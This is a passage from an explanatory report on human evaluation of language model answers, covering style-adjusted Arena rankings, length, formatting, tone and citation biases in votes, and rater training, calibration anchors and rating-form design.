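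A rewriting model might also correct a mistake without being asked, and raters would then credit the original model with an accuracy it didn't have. As with matched pairs, checking the claims in every rewrite takes expert time, and it may cost more than the rating itself when the answers are long. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* concluded that models differ in meaning as well as in wording, so a faithful rewrite may preserve part of what makes a model recognisable.

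The team can then repeat the guessing question to see whether the masking worked. With 100 raters in each round, a fall in the index from 0.30 to 0.10 could be due to chance, because the margin of error on the difference is about 0.24. With 400 in each round, the margin is about 0.12, which is small enough to distinguish such a fall from chance. If the index hardly changes, the masking has removed tables and altered wording without making the models much harder to recognise.

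## Regressions on millions of votes: length, formatting, tone and citations

Masking changes an answer before the rater sees it and can damage it. An evaluator can instead leave the answers unchanged, let people vote, and then estimate how much of each model's score came from style. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has published style-adjusted rankings since August 2024. Arena reports more than 82 million votes across its services, so chance should have little influence on these estimates, but it is much harder to say what they measure.

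### Adding length to the vote model

The plain Bradley–Terry model predicts a vote from the strengths of the two language models, a and b. Li and colleagues added a term for the difference in length between the two answers:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + w × d)))

Here d is the difference in length and w is the length coefficient, the weight given to length when the models' strengths are held fixed. Software estimates w and all the strengths together from the votes. The full version adds three similar terms, for headings, lists and bold text.

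The calculation of d appears in the original version of their post, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), which carries the name of the research group behind the site. LMSYS counts tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and divides the difference between the two answers by their combined length:

(length A − length B) / (length A + length B)

LMSYS divides the difference in length between two answers by their combined length, so a 20-token difference counts for more between short answers, where a reader would notice it. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 20/1,020, or 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 20/60, or 0.33. LMSYS then standardises this value, so that d = 1 means a difference of one standard deviation.

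| Terms in the regression | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

With all four terms in the regression, the length coefficient is 0.249, or about 43 points on the leaderboard's scale. If two models are equally strong, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other has odds of 1.28 to 1 (exp(0.249)), or a 56% chance of winning. At two standard deviations, the chance is 62%. An answer with one standard deviation more lists has only a 50.8% chance.

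The regression can separate length from ability only because each model's answers vary in length. If model A always wrote twice as much as every opponent, nobody could tell whether it won because of its length or its ability. In practice, A sometimes writes the shorter answer, and if it wins less often when it does, the regression attributes the difference to length.

The coefficient for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 when the regression also includes length. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so without a length term, the list coefficient includes part of the effect of length. The length coefficient can likewise include the effect of anything else that makes answers longer, including useful content.

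### Models that rose and fell

The table shows how some models' ranks changed when LMSYS adjusted for length and markdown. Models can share a rank if their scores are too close to separate.

| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
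| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini had tied with Claude 3.5 Sonnet for sixth place, but both fell well below it. LMSYS also wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but the model kept the same overall rank and gained only one place on hard prompts.

The adjusted ranking looked more plausible to people who had wondered why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low. This is weak evidence that the adjustment improved accuracy, because the same doubts had prompted the analysis.

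How far a model's ranking moves depends on its style as well as on the coefficients, so a cue that has little effect on average can still matter a good deal for one model. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 14th when LMSYS adjusted for length alone, but to 8th when it adjusted for markdown alone, presumably because the model used little formatting.

### Tone, emoji and Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Arena extended the method to emoji and tone. It had a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, sort the answers by tone into five classes from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers won 64% of the time against neutral ones and 78% against negative ones. Neutral answers lost more often than they won against every other tone except negative. Even very negative answers beat them 54% of the time, which Arena attributed to requests such as "Roast me", where the user wants an insult.

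These are raw win rates, so they reflect tone along with every other difference between the answers. The classifier counted "slightly dismissive" answers as negative in tone. That description could fit a refusal to help, which voters may mark down for reasons other than its tone.

When Arena adjusted for tone, emoji and formatting together, Grok 3 fell and Claude 3.7, which has a plainer style, rose. An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick also fell. It had caused a dispute earlier that month because Meta released a different version to the public from the one voters had rated. Simon Willison (2025) quoted Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, added the public version to the site and tightened its rules for companies.

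A style adjustment could have lowered the experimental version's score, but it would not have revealed that the downloadable model was a different one. It also covers only the features analysts measure, and a company that trains a model to win votes may find others. LMArena published a ranking without style terms alongside *Arena-Rank*, the announcement of its open-source ranking software, and the experimental Maverick was still in the top ten.

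### Arena's default ranking in late 2026

Arena's main text ranking appears to adjust for length and formatting by default, but not for tone. The evidence is indirect. According to an August 2025 entry in its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena made "ordinary Bradley-Terry" the default for search models because style had different effects there, which implies that other rankings used the style adjustment. In 2026 a user, andreferretti, pointed out in *Text style control is out of sync* that a public table of style-adjusted scores lacked a model from the site's top ten, and Arena's staff updated the table.

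In April 2025, Arena said it would soon add sentiment control to every category. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the changelog covers every change to the ranking method since July 2025, and its entries up to 26 October 2026 don't mention tone or emoji. Arena could have added the control before the log began, but nothing in the entries suggests that it did.

In May 2026, Arena added terms for two other biases. It had begun to turn a tenth of its ordinary conversations with one model into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Adjusting for position is much safer than adjusting for length, because being on the left can't make an answer more useful.

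Arena's *Product Changelog* lists two more additions from July 2026. One is a ranking that accounts for factual accuracy, which addresses substance directly instead of subtracting the effect of style from votes. The other ranks models using reward models based on millions of users' preferences. Unless Arena corrects for style there too, these reward models may favor long answers, as the voters do.

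### Citations that support nothing

On Arena's search service, models search the web and cite what they find. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 12,000 votes from the service's first seven weeks. The length coefficient was 0.334, enough to raise the longer answer's chance of winning an otherwise even match from 50% to 58%. For simple factual questions, the coefficient was only 0.156, which would raise that chance to 54%.

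A ranking that applies one length coefficient to every question would therefore subtract too much on factual questions and too little on others. The right coefficient also depends on who votes. The coefficients are lower on SciArena, the site for scientific questions.

Voters also preferred answers with more citations (0.209, or 55%). To find out whether the content of the cited pages mattered, Miroyan and colleagues took about 800 conversations and used a language model to split the answers into separate claims and classify each cited page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. Votes increased with the number of supporting citations (0.29) and almost as much with the number of irrelevant ones (0.27). Either coefficient corresponds to a win rate of about 57% in an otherwise even match. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

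The most likely explanation is that voters notice citations but seldom open them. Voters may still care somewhat about what a page contains, because 800 conversations with automatic labels can't establish that the two effects are equal. Some of the irrelevant pages also dealt with a related subject or supported a slightly different claim, and a voter might reasonably value them. Miroyan and colleagues described the whole analysis as purely correlational.

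Citing Wikipedia was associated with fewer votes (−0.071), and citing social media with more (0.057). When the researchers read rejected answers that cited Wikipedia, they found that its articles were often too broad for the question or that the user had needed current information. In one example, about sports news, the winning answer cited a news outlet with more recent information, which was a good reason to prefer it regardless of the voter's opinion of Wikipedia.

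The researchers also compared one model with and without web search on Arena's general chat service, where they hid the citations to avoid swaying voters. The search version won 143 times, lost 156 times and tied 245 times. It did significantly better on factual questions, so searching must have improved those answers in ways voters could notice without seeing citations.

### Loading time

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) ranks models by votes from users of the company's chat application. During a conversation, the application sometimes offers the user answers from two unnamed models, and the user can decline before seeing them. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than the other won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%.

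Scale AI adjusts for length, markdown and the time each answer takes to load. Users preferred slower-loading answers, and Scale AI suggested that people unconsciously take a longer wait as a sign of more careful thought. This fits the earlier finding that stored answers earned fewer thumbs-up when they appeared all at once.

| Model | Length only | Markdown only | Loading time only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
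| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 → 4 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 2 | 1 → 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 → 1 | 2 → 2 | 2 → 1 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) | 2 → 3 | 2 → 3 | 2 → 7 | 2 → 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 → 10 | 5 → 3 | 5 → 3 | 5 → 8 |
| o3 | 9 → 10 | 9 → 5 | 9 → 11 | 9 → 9 |

The markdown adjustment helped o3, which often sent plain text, but the other two adjustments cancelled the gain. The loading-time adjustment is harder to defend for the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1. That version is slow because it works through a problem before it answers, and Scale AI found that Claude's thinking versions beat the ordinary ones on difficult prompts. Some of the advantage associated with slowness therefore probably came from better answers, and adjusting for loading time can remove the effect of that quality along with the effect of the wait. Scale AI acknowledged that a variable missing from its regression could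 explain these correlations.

### Bias or better answers

Length raises the same problem, since longer answers may also be better. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset of human preferences, the preferred answers were 19% longer for coding, 9% longer for general questions and 4% longer for multilingual ones. A simple preference for length would not obviously produce such different gaps. The paper suggests that people may think longer answers contain more relevant information.

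Suppose the length coefficient is 0.25, of which 0.15 comes from bias and 0.10 from useful content. Adjusting for length then takes about 43 points from a model whose answers are one standard deviation longer than its rivals'. Bias accounts for 26 of those points, and removing the other 17 is an over-adjustment because they came from useful content.

Collecting more votes can't determine how the coefficient divides. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) proved this in *BA-DPO* for a vote model in which each annotator has a separate bias. For example, when two answers differ only in length and whatever content comes with it, one annotator might choose the longer answer 77% of the time and another 65%, which correspond to log-odds of 1.2 and 0.6. Every row of the table predicts the same votes.

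| Real value of the longer answer | First annotator's bias | Second annotator's bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0 | −0.6 |

In the first row, both annotators are biased towards longer answers. In the last, the first annotator is fair and the second undervalues longer answers. We can infer from the votes that the two biases differ by 0.6, but not the value of either one. Arena's length coefficient likewise combines the voters' average bias with the actual value of the extra length.

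An evaluator needs evidence from outside the votes to separate the effect of length from the effect of content. Ferrara and colleagues suggested using a small set of judgements from annotators known to be unbiased. Controlled rewrites are another source of evidence. In one such experiment, raters usually rejected padded answers, which gives some reason to think that part of Arena's length coefficient reflects content.

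LMSYS acknowledged that "our analysis is still observational" and said it was looking forward to randomised trials of length and markdown. Arena repeated the warning when it added tone to its analysis. Its changelog lists no such trial up to late October 2026, although Arena might not record experiments there. A trial of markdown would be fairly simple, since the site could show the same answer with formatting to some voters and without it to others. Length would still be as hard to isolate as it is in controlled rewrites.

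### Differences between annotators

Ferrara and colleagues applied their method to MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers and experts compared 10,461 pairs of answers, with four people judging each pair. When one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, annotators who had a preference chose the longer one 73% of the time. They chose answers with markdown over answers without it about as often, by 2.7 to 1.

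Individual annotators may be far from these averages. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined pairs on which annotators disagreed and found frequent disputes over how much detail an answer should give and when formatting was appropriate, which it treats as differences in personal taste. If so, applying the same length correction to everyone's votes would overcorrect for some annotators and undercorrect for others.

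Measuring each person's taste takes many votes. Ferrara and colleagues tested their method on 60 simulated annotators whose biases they had set. With about 400 votes from each, the estimated biases correlated with the true ones at 0.95 or higher. MultiPref averages 136 votes per annotator, excluding ties, and only about 80 of those involve a large difference in length. With 80 votes, a rate of 73% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so two annotators with identical tastes could easily appear 14 points apart.

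The researchers also showed how over-adjustment can affect a model trained on such votes. A small language model's answers averaged about 295 tokens before this training and 385 after it. When the researchers added an existing length penalty at its published strength, the answers shrank to 138 tokens, but the model used more markdown than it did without the penalty, so suppressing one cue had strengthened another. An AI judge scored the short answers below those from before the training, though this judge tends to favour longer answers.

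Ferrara and colleagues' own method removed about half of the added length. They pointed out that length has no natural target, so the figure doesn't show whether half was the right amount.

### Votes that stay wrong

A length term in the regression would not change what raters pay attention to, even if it captured their bias exactly. Suppose 60 of 100 voters choose the long, wrong answer about February 1900. The regression can reduce the credit that the model that wrote it receives for those votes, but it would make the same reduction if the long answer were right, because its only information about the date comes from the voters.

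If some of those voters overlooked the error because the answer looked thorough, adjusting the totals can't recover the choice they would have made after checking. The correction also applies to the models' scores, not to individual votes, so a developer who trains a new model on the raw votes still gets 60 in favour of 29 days.

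## Comparisons of rater groups, training and calibration references

Evaluators who can't correct votes after collecting them can try to collect better ones, either by recruiting raters who know the subject or by training raters before they start. Most projects that do one also do the other, and very few experiments have changed only the training, so it is hard to tell which helped.

### Researchers as voters

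On SciArena, researchers ask questions about the scientific literature. A search system picks 30 relevant passages and abstracts, two randomly chosen models each write an answer from them, and the researcher votes for the better answer. In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed 20,832 votes. The site's first voters were 102 PhD and graduate students from four broad fields. Each had published at least two peer-reviewed papers and had an hour of training with a team member.

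SciArena also hides some of the style that voters on Chatbot Arena can see. It prompts the models to write plain text, then uses another language model to remove any leftover markdown and put all citations into one format.

To check the votes, Zhao and colleagues took 100 questions from each field and had a second researcher with a similar background judge the same answers. The second verdict matched the first 82% of the time. When the original voters judged pairs again at least two weeks later, they repeated their verdict 94% of the time. If the researchers had held the same opinions and differed only through carelessness, they would have matched each other about as often as they matched themselves. The 12-point gap suggests that their opinions differed in stable ways, although some of them may have remembered their earlier votes.

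The table compares SciArena's coefficients with those from the two general sites.

| Coefficient | Chatbot Arena | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.141 |
| Number of citations | – | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | – | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | – | 0.27 | −0.154 |

SciArena's length coefficient of 0.141 gives the longer answer a 53.5% chance of winning an otherwise even match, compared with 56% on Chatbot Arena and 58% on Search Arena. The contrast is bigger in the last row, where irrelevant citations won votes on Search Arena but lost them on SciArena. These two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the SciArena figure comes from 3,000 votes and also includes citations that contradicted the answer. Still, the researchers voting on SciArena evidently paid some attention to whether a citation fitted the claim.

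The hour of training may not explain why SciArena's voters differed from Search Arena's. SciArena's voters were also experts who could read the sources and asked about their own fields, and a researcher may recognise a cited paper without opening it. The kind of question alone could explain much of the gap in length's influence, because length also had much less influence on Search Arena's untrained voters when the question was simple and factual.

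The plain format probably explains less, since markdown accounted for little of the length effect on Chatbot Arena.

There may also be a purely statistical reason. If Zhao and colleagues standardised length as LMSYS did, their coefficient measures the effect of one standard deviation. SciArena's two models work from the same passages under the same instructions, so their answers may be closer in length than those on a general site. One standard deviation would then be a smaller difference in length, and the coefficient would be smaller even if voters cared just as much about each extra sentence.

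Measuring the effect of the training would have required a second group of equally qualified researchers who voted without it. The site also accepts votes from the wider research community, and three of the paper's authors reviewed 150 of them. They didn't know enough to judge 17, and considered 74% of the rest clearly reasonable, 17% debatable and 9% wrong. This is mildly encouraging about voters who hadn't been trained, but the reviewers knew which answer each voter had chosen, which may have made them more likely to accept it.

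### A reanalysis with a different answer about length

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes, excluding ties. Their regression resembles the Bradley–Terry model with a length term, but also lets effects vary by subject, question type and model pair. It includes the number of citations, the variety of sources cited, and a measure of how much of each answer's content is missing from the other.

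Length had no significant effect on an answer's chance of winning. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival was 1.2 percentage points less likely to win, with a 95% interval from 3.4 points less likely to 1.0 point more likely. Content that the other answer lacked raised the chance of winning by 4.2 points per standard deviation.

Longer answers usually contain more of that content, so the earlier coefficient of 0.141 probably included some of its effect. If so, SciArena's voters were rewarding additional material rather than length itself. However, the measure of content is crude because it compares the meaning of the two texts automatically and counts new errors as well as new facts.

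The same analysis gave a very different result for ResearchQA, another collection of answers to research questions. An answer one standard deviation longer was 21.4 percentage points more likely to win (95% interval 13.9 to 29.0), so it would win an otherwise even match about 71% of the time. The raters were 31 PhD-level annotators who, like SciArena's voters, could check the cited sources. Expert knowledge and access to sources therefore don't guarantee a small length effect.

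The ResearchQA figure is much less certain than its interval suggests. It comes from 169 comparisons, about five per annotator, all between GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The regression had no term for which model wrote an answer. If one of the two usually wrote longer answers that were also more accurate, the length coefficient would have included the effect of accuracy. SciArena's votes cover 23 models, so an analyst can better separate a model's ability from the length of its answers.

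Hou and colleagues suggested that the annotators, the procedures or the answers themselves might explain the discrepancy, and described all their results as correlations. Together, the two datasets make it seem unlikely that experts have a fixed level of length bias that a team could look up and subtract.

### Three ways to train crowdworkers

Experiments that vary the training give better evidence about its effects. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) used a task with a known right answer. Crowdworkers read five passages, which were stories, local news articles or recipes, and said whether a person or a machine had written each one. The machine was GPT-3, then a leading language model.

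A first group of 390 untrained people were right 50% of the time, no better than chance. Clark and colleagues classified the reasons given in 150 of the group's comments. Nearly half the reasons concerned form, such as spelling, grammar or style, and only a quarter concerned content. By then, form was a poor guide because GPT-3's text had good spelling and punctuation.

Three further groups of 390 people then did the same task after a short training:

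- Written instructions told people to look for repetition and factual mistakes, and warned that grammar, spelling and style could mislead them.
- The examples training gave people three practice passages. After each guess, they saw the right answer and an explanation.
- The comparison training paired each practice passage with one from the other source, written from the same prompt, and asked which of the two the machine had written.

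| Training | Correct | Answers marked "definitely" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Instructions | 52% | 49% |
| Examples | 55% | 65% |
| Comparison | 53% | 53% |

Each group made 1,950 judgements, so the margin of error on a difference between two groups is about three percentage points. Only the gain from examples was statistically significant, and it wasn't significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately.

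The last column suggests that raters' own opinions may be a poor guide to whether a training session was useful. After the examples, people were right 5 points more often but said "definitely" about 14 points more often, so their confidence grew more than their accuracy.

The examples did change what people looked at. In a new sample of comments, half the reasons concerned content, twice the earlier share, while the share about form fell from 47% to 33%. Paying attention to content evidently wasn't enough. Someone who checks a news story's facts instead of its spelling still has to know whether those facts are true, and a short practice session can't teach that.

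The untrained group came from the earlier study, so differences in recruitment may explain some of the small gains. Pay also rose with the amount of reading, from $1.25 without training to $2.25 for the comparison version. Spotting machine-written text is also a different skill from judging an answer, because a rater can look up the rule for leap years but can't look up who wrote a recipe.

The written instructions are still the closest thing to a direct test of warning people about surface cues, and they made little difference. Randomised tests of training or warnings for people who rate the quality of model outputs appear to be very rare, with few, if any, published between 2024 and 2026.

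Hou and colleagues added a sentence telling four AI judges not to let length influence their evaluation of the SciArena answers, and between 1% and 3% of the decisions changed. Even if every changed decision had switched from the longer answer to the shorter one, the longer answers' win rate would have fallen by only about three points. Three of the four judges had length effects of 9 to 11 points on the same data. People might respond better to a warning than language models do, but the tasting experiments give some reason to doubt that raters can set aside an impression when asked.

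### Warnings and practice in workplace ratings

Employers have studied rater training for much longer, because supervisors who assess staff are also prone to the halo effect. *Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) reviewed four kinds of training. Rater error training warns people about common mistakes such as halo and leniency. Performance dimension training teaches the categories on the rating form, and behavioural observation training teaches people to notice and record what someone does. Frame-of-reference training has people practise on examples until they share a standard for each score.

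The review also treated halo and leniency separately from accuracy. The distinction matters because a warning about halo can reduce it while making the ratings less accurate. Suppose an answer deserves five out of five for both clarity and correctness. A rater who has just been told that similar scores are a sign of halo may give it a five and a three. The scores then show less halo, but the three is wrong.

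Organisational psychologists introduced frame-of-reference training in 1981, after warning raters about errors had produced inconsistent results. In a typical session of about 45 minutes, the trainer reads out the scales and describes behaviour that would earn a high, middling or low score on each. The trainees watch a video of someone at work, score the performance on their own, and compare their scores on a whiteboard. The trainer then reveals the target scores and explains them.

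Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012) updated the 1994 review in *Rater training revisited*, with more than four times as many studies, and concluded that frame-of-reference training improves accuracy. This finding and the small gain from examples in Clark and colleagues' experiment are reasonable grounds for spending a training session on scored practice instead of a list of biases.

Accuracy in this research usually means closeness to experts' scores, which complicates using the method on text. If the experts like long answers, the training will pass that preference on, and the raters will look more accurate for having learned it. The wine panels that learned from an earlier panel's scores had the same weakness. A text evaluator can partly avoid it by basing the target score for correctness on checked facts and writing down the reason for each lost point, much as a professional translator marks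 errors in a translation.

Control groups often had no practice, so part of the benefit of training may come from rehearsing the task rather than learning the standard. A team could test this by giving a comparison group the same practice answers without the target scores.

Frame-of-reference training had no significant effect on the quality of assessments in Maniar's *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*. In that study, 47 surgeons scored trainees who were stitching and tying knots, and a random half of the surgeons were trained first. About two dozen surgeons in each group is too few to rule out a modest benefit. Surgeons may also already agree on what a good knot looks like and have had little to learn, in which case training would help crowdworkers more than specialists.

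### Scored example answers and a calibration meeting

For text, a set of scored answers serves the same purpose as the practice video. On a correctness scale for the question about February 1900, the example for a score of 5 could be the short answer that gives 28 days and states the rule about centuries. The example for a 3 might give 28 days but include the false claim that 1900 isn't divisible by 4. An answer of 29 days would score 1.

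People who choose calibration examples also need to check the examples' style. If every answer scored 5 is neatly formatted and every answer scored 1 is a single messy line, raters may learn to score the formatting. Including both a plain and a polished answer at each score is a plausible precaution, but it still needs testing.

Raters who are given scored examples usually also attend a meeting. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) describes one such protocol from the software company Salesforce. Three contracted raters scored recorded calls with a customer-service AI from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, using written descriptions of what a 1, a 3 and a 5 meant. The steps would be the same for text.

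Each rater first scored the same five calls alone. The three then met with a moderator, discussed their disagreements one quality at a time and agreed on how to interpret the unclear parts of the form. They then scored 209 recordings, each in a different random order. The researchers had deliberately damaged 57 of the recordings, for example by adding noise, and the raters didn't know which ones.

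The raters still agreed poorly. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance, lay between −0.15 and 0.08 on all eight qualities. Sayyad and colleagues attribute this to scores that bunched at the top of the scale. When almost every call gets a 5, raters will match most of the time by chance, and there is very little variation from which to calculate alpha.

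That explanation fits the AI's handling of accents, where the average score was 4.88 and all three raters were within a point of each other on 88.5% of recordings. It doesn't fit sound quality during interruptions, where the average was 3.20, well below the top of the scale, and the three were within a point on only 17.7%. On clarity of speech, one rater's scores averaged 3.74 and another's 4.85. A calibration meeting is supposed to prevent such a gap, and the written descriptions of each score hadn't prevented it either.

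Agreement might have been even worse without the meeting, but no group of raters skipped it, so we can't tell whether it helped. Five calls may be too few to cover eight qualities, especially if none contains a bad interruption.

The deliberately damaged clips were more informative. For audio clarity, the average correlation between two raters' rankings was 0.47 across all the recordings but only 0.07 across the ordinary calls. Evidently the raters could hear damage, but the ordinary calls differed too little in clarity for them to agree on a ranking. Without the damaged clips, the team might have concluded that its raters couldn't judge audio at all.

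*I code or AI code* (2026), a study of classroom observation, used a longer procedure. Observers trained for two days with a certified trainer, scored five samples alone, and then had individual feedback and a group discussion. They repeated the exercise with five new samples. The second round is worth copying because it lets the trainer see whether the first discussion changed anything before the real scoring begins.

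### Hidden references and anchors

Audio engineers go further and build the calibration references into the test. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, publishes a listening test called MUSHRA ("multi stimulus test with hidden reference and anchor"). Engineers use it to compare systems that compress sound with a noticeable loss of quality.

In ITU's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015), the listener can play the original recording at any time and scores several unlabelled versions of it out of 100. One of these is the original itself, and at least two are anchors, which are copies degraded by a known amount. The low anchor contains nothing above 3.5 kilohertz, so it sounds muffled, and the middle anchor contains nothing above 7 kilohertz.

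A competent listener should score the hidden original near 100 and the anchors clearly lower. ITU therefore excludes anyone who scores the hidden original below 90 on more than 15% of the items, or the middle anchor above 90 on more than 15%. If over a quarter of the listeners score the middle anchor above 90 on an item, the filter may not have damaged that recording noticeably, and that item should not be a reason to exclude anyone.

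The number of items affects how fair the rule is. With 20 items, a listener has to fail at least four to exceed 15%. A listener who fails one item in ten on average has about a 13% chance of failing that many, and one who fails three in ten has an 89% chance. With only 10 items, two failures are enough, and the first listener's risk of exclusion doubles to 26%.

A text evaluator could use a checked, correct answer as the hidden reference and an answer with planted errors as the poor anchor. The ITU advises that anchors should have faults similar to those of the systems under test. Current language models seldom make grammatical mistakes, so their anchors would contain fluent, plausible false statements.

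The anchor should also look at least as good as the reference. If the wrong answer is short and untidy, a rater who judges only by appearance will rank it last and pass the check. That rater would fail if the reference were the two-sentence answer about February and the anchor were the long, formatted one.

ITU's exception for anchors that many listeners score highly doesn't transfer to text. Filtering that hardly anyone can hear matters little to listeners, but an answer that says February 1900 had 29 days is wrong even if every rater misses the error. When more than a quarter of raters approve of a poor anchor, the team should first check its own answer key. If the key is right, the raters share a weakness, and dropping the item would hide it.

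It is harder to establish whether anchors make scores steadier. One of ITU's premises is that suitable anchors allow "stable use of the subjective rating scale", but ITU also warns that anchors can affect the results. Both seem likely. A very poor answer in every batch gives raters the same low point each time, which should help with the "rubber yardstick" problem. It may also make the other answers look better and more alike than they would without it. For text, a team could find out by giving only half its raters batches with anchors, then comparing how much each group's scores for the same answers drift. Pairwise comparison has no rating scale to stabilize, but a hidden pair with a known better answer still shows whether a rater is reading the content.

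Hidden repeats are simpler to add than anchors, and they catch a different fault, inconsistency. ITU (2014) describes a way to grade listeners on the same three abilities that food scientists check in their assessors, and it also uses repeated items. With text, the gap between repeats has to be long enough for the rater to forget the item, and SciArena's two weeks is a sensible minimum. Repeats can't replace anchors, because a rater who always prefers the longer answer will pass a repeat test.

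Excluding raters also has drawbacks. ITU notes that screening listeners makes a test more efficient but can limit how widely the results apply, and it advises caution about removing people after the test, since listeners differ in which faults they notice. In a hedonic test of model answers, there's no reason to exclude someone who likes the long answer about February. In a test of correctness, the team can exclude that person but should measure the remaining raters' accuracy on new items, because some of them will have done well on the items used to select them partly by luck.

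## Experiments on the rating form and on the means of checking

Besides training raters, a team can change the rating form or make answers easier to check, for example by giving raters each answer's sources or more time. Food scientists have shown that the form alone can distort a rating.

### Aroma reported as sweetness

Clark and Lawless (1994), in *Limiting Response Alternatives in Time-Intensity Scaling*, served panelists two drinks with the same sweetener, one of which also contained an aromatic flavouring. The panelists rated each drink repeatedly over 90 seconds. When sweetness was the only scale on the form, they rated the flavoured drink as sweeter. Adding a scale for flavour reduced this difference but did not eliminate it.

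The part that disappeared was probably dumping, since panelists without a flavour scale could report the aroma only as sweetness. The rest may have been a real effect of smell on taste. The review *Dynamic Instrumental and Sensory Methods Used to Link Aroma Release* describes such effects in tests that ruled out dumping, for instance by training the panel. It also cites an experiment in which the smell of sardines made weak salt solutions seem saltier but the smell of carrots did not. If people had been recording any smell as salt, the smell of carrots should have had the same effect.

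Two other results from Clark and Lawless matter for form design. Panelists who had used both scales in an earlier session dumped just as much when they were later given only one scale. In one study, adding the flavour scale lowered the sweetness ratings of plain sugar water, perhaps because panelists divided one sensation between two scales.

Later researchers have treated having too few rating scales as a design flaw. *Effects of Visual Priming on Taste-Odor Interaction* lists it as a limitation of its own experiment. In *Individual Differences in Sweetness Ratings and Cross-Modal Aroma-Taste Interactions*, 129 young adults rated sweet aroma and sweet taste on separate scales.

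If raters of text behave like these tasters, their scores on a form with only a correctness scale will also reflect their opinions of layout and tone. Adding a style scale should then make the correctness score depend less on style. It might also lower the correctness score of a plain but correct answer, as adding the flavour scale lowered the sugar water's score.

An extra scale remedies dumping but not the halo effect, which seemed to influence the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' swapped-prompt test even though the form listed each type of error separately. No one seems to have directly tested adding a style scale for text yet, but researchers have tested whether rating each criterion in a separate task reduces the halo effect.

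### One criterion at a time

Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment*, had Japanese crowdworkers rate 50 restaurant reviews and 36 personal profiles, all written by other crowdworkers. They rated coherence, organisation, writing style, readability and overall quality, each on a five-point scale. Workers first rated one criterion per task, and in a later round rated all five together.

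The table shows how much a worker's scores varied. Five identical scores for one text would give a variance between criteria of zero.

| Variance in a worker's scores | One criterion per task | All five together | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between criteria, reviews | 0.538 | 0.338 | −37% |
| Between criteria, profiles | 0.558 | 0.404 | −28% |
| Between texts, reviews | 0.947 | 0.744 | −21% |
| Between texts, profiles | 1.019 | 0.907 | −11% |

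Workers who rated everything at once gave each text more similar scores across the five criteria, as expected from a halo effect. They also gave different texts more similar scores, so some of the change came from a general drift towards the middle of the scale. But the scores converged more across criteria than across texts, which a general drift wouldn't explain.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the single-criterion tasks appeared on different days. A person's mood or strictness can change from day to day, and that alone would make scores from separate tasks vary more. Workers also chose which tasks to do, and many took part in both rounds. The experiment had no criterion for factual accuracy, so it can't show whether separate tasks make raters better at spotting mistakes. Separate tasks also cost twice as much, at 10 cents for five single ratings compared with 5 cents for one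 task covering all five criteria.

*RankME* (2018) came closer to separating style from substance. Crowdworkers used a six-point scale to rate 300 short texts that three programs had generated from structured data. They rated naturalness (could a native speaker have written this?), informativeness (does the text convey all the useful data?) and overall quality, and the paper reports the correlations between these ratings.

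| Pair of ratings | Rated together | Rated in separate tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness and overall quality | 0.54 | −0.01 |
| Informativeness and overall quality | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| Naturalness and informativeness | 0.15 | −0.18 |

When people rated everything together, their overall score followed how natural the text sounded and was unrelated to how much of the data it conveyed. The pattern reversed when they gave the ratings in separate tasks. The three workers who judged each text also agreed more about overall quality in the separate tasks, with a coefficient of 0.41 instead of 0.02, where 1 is perfect agreement.

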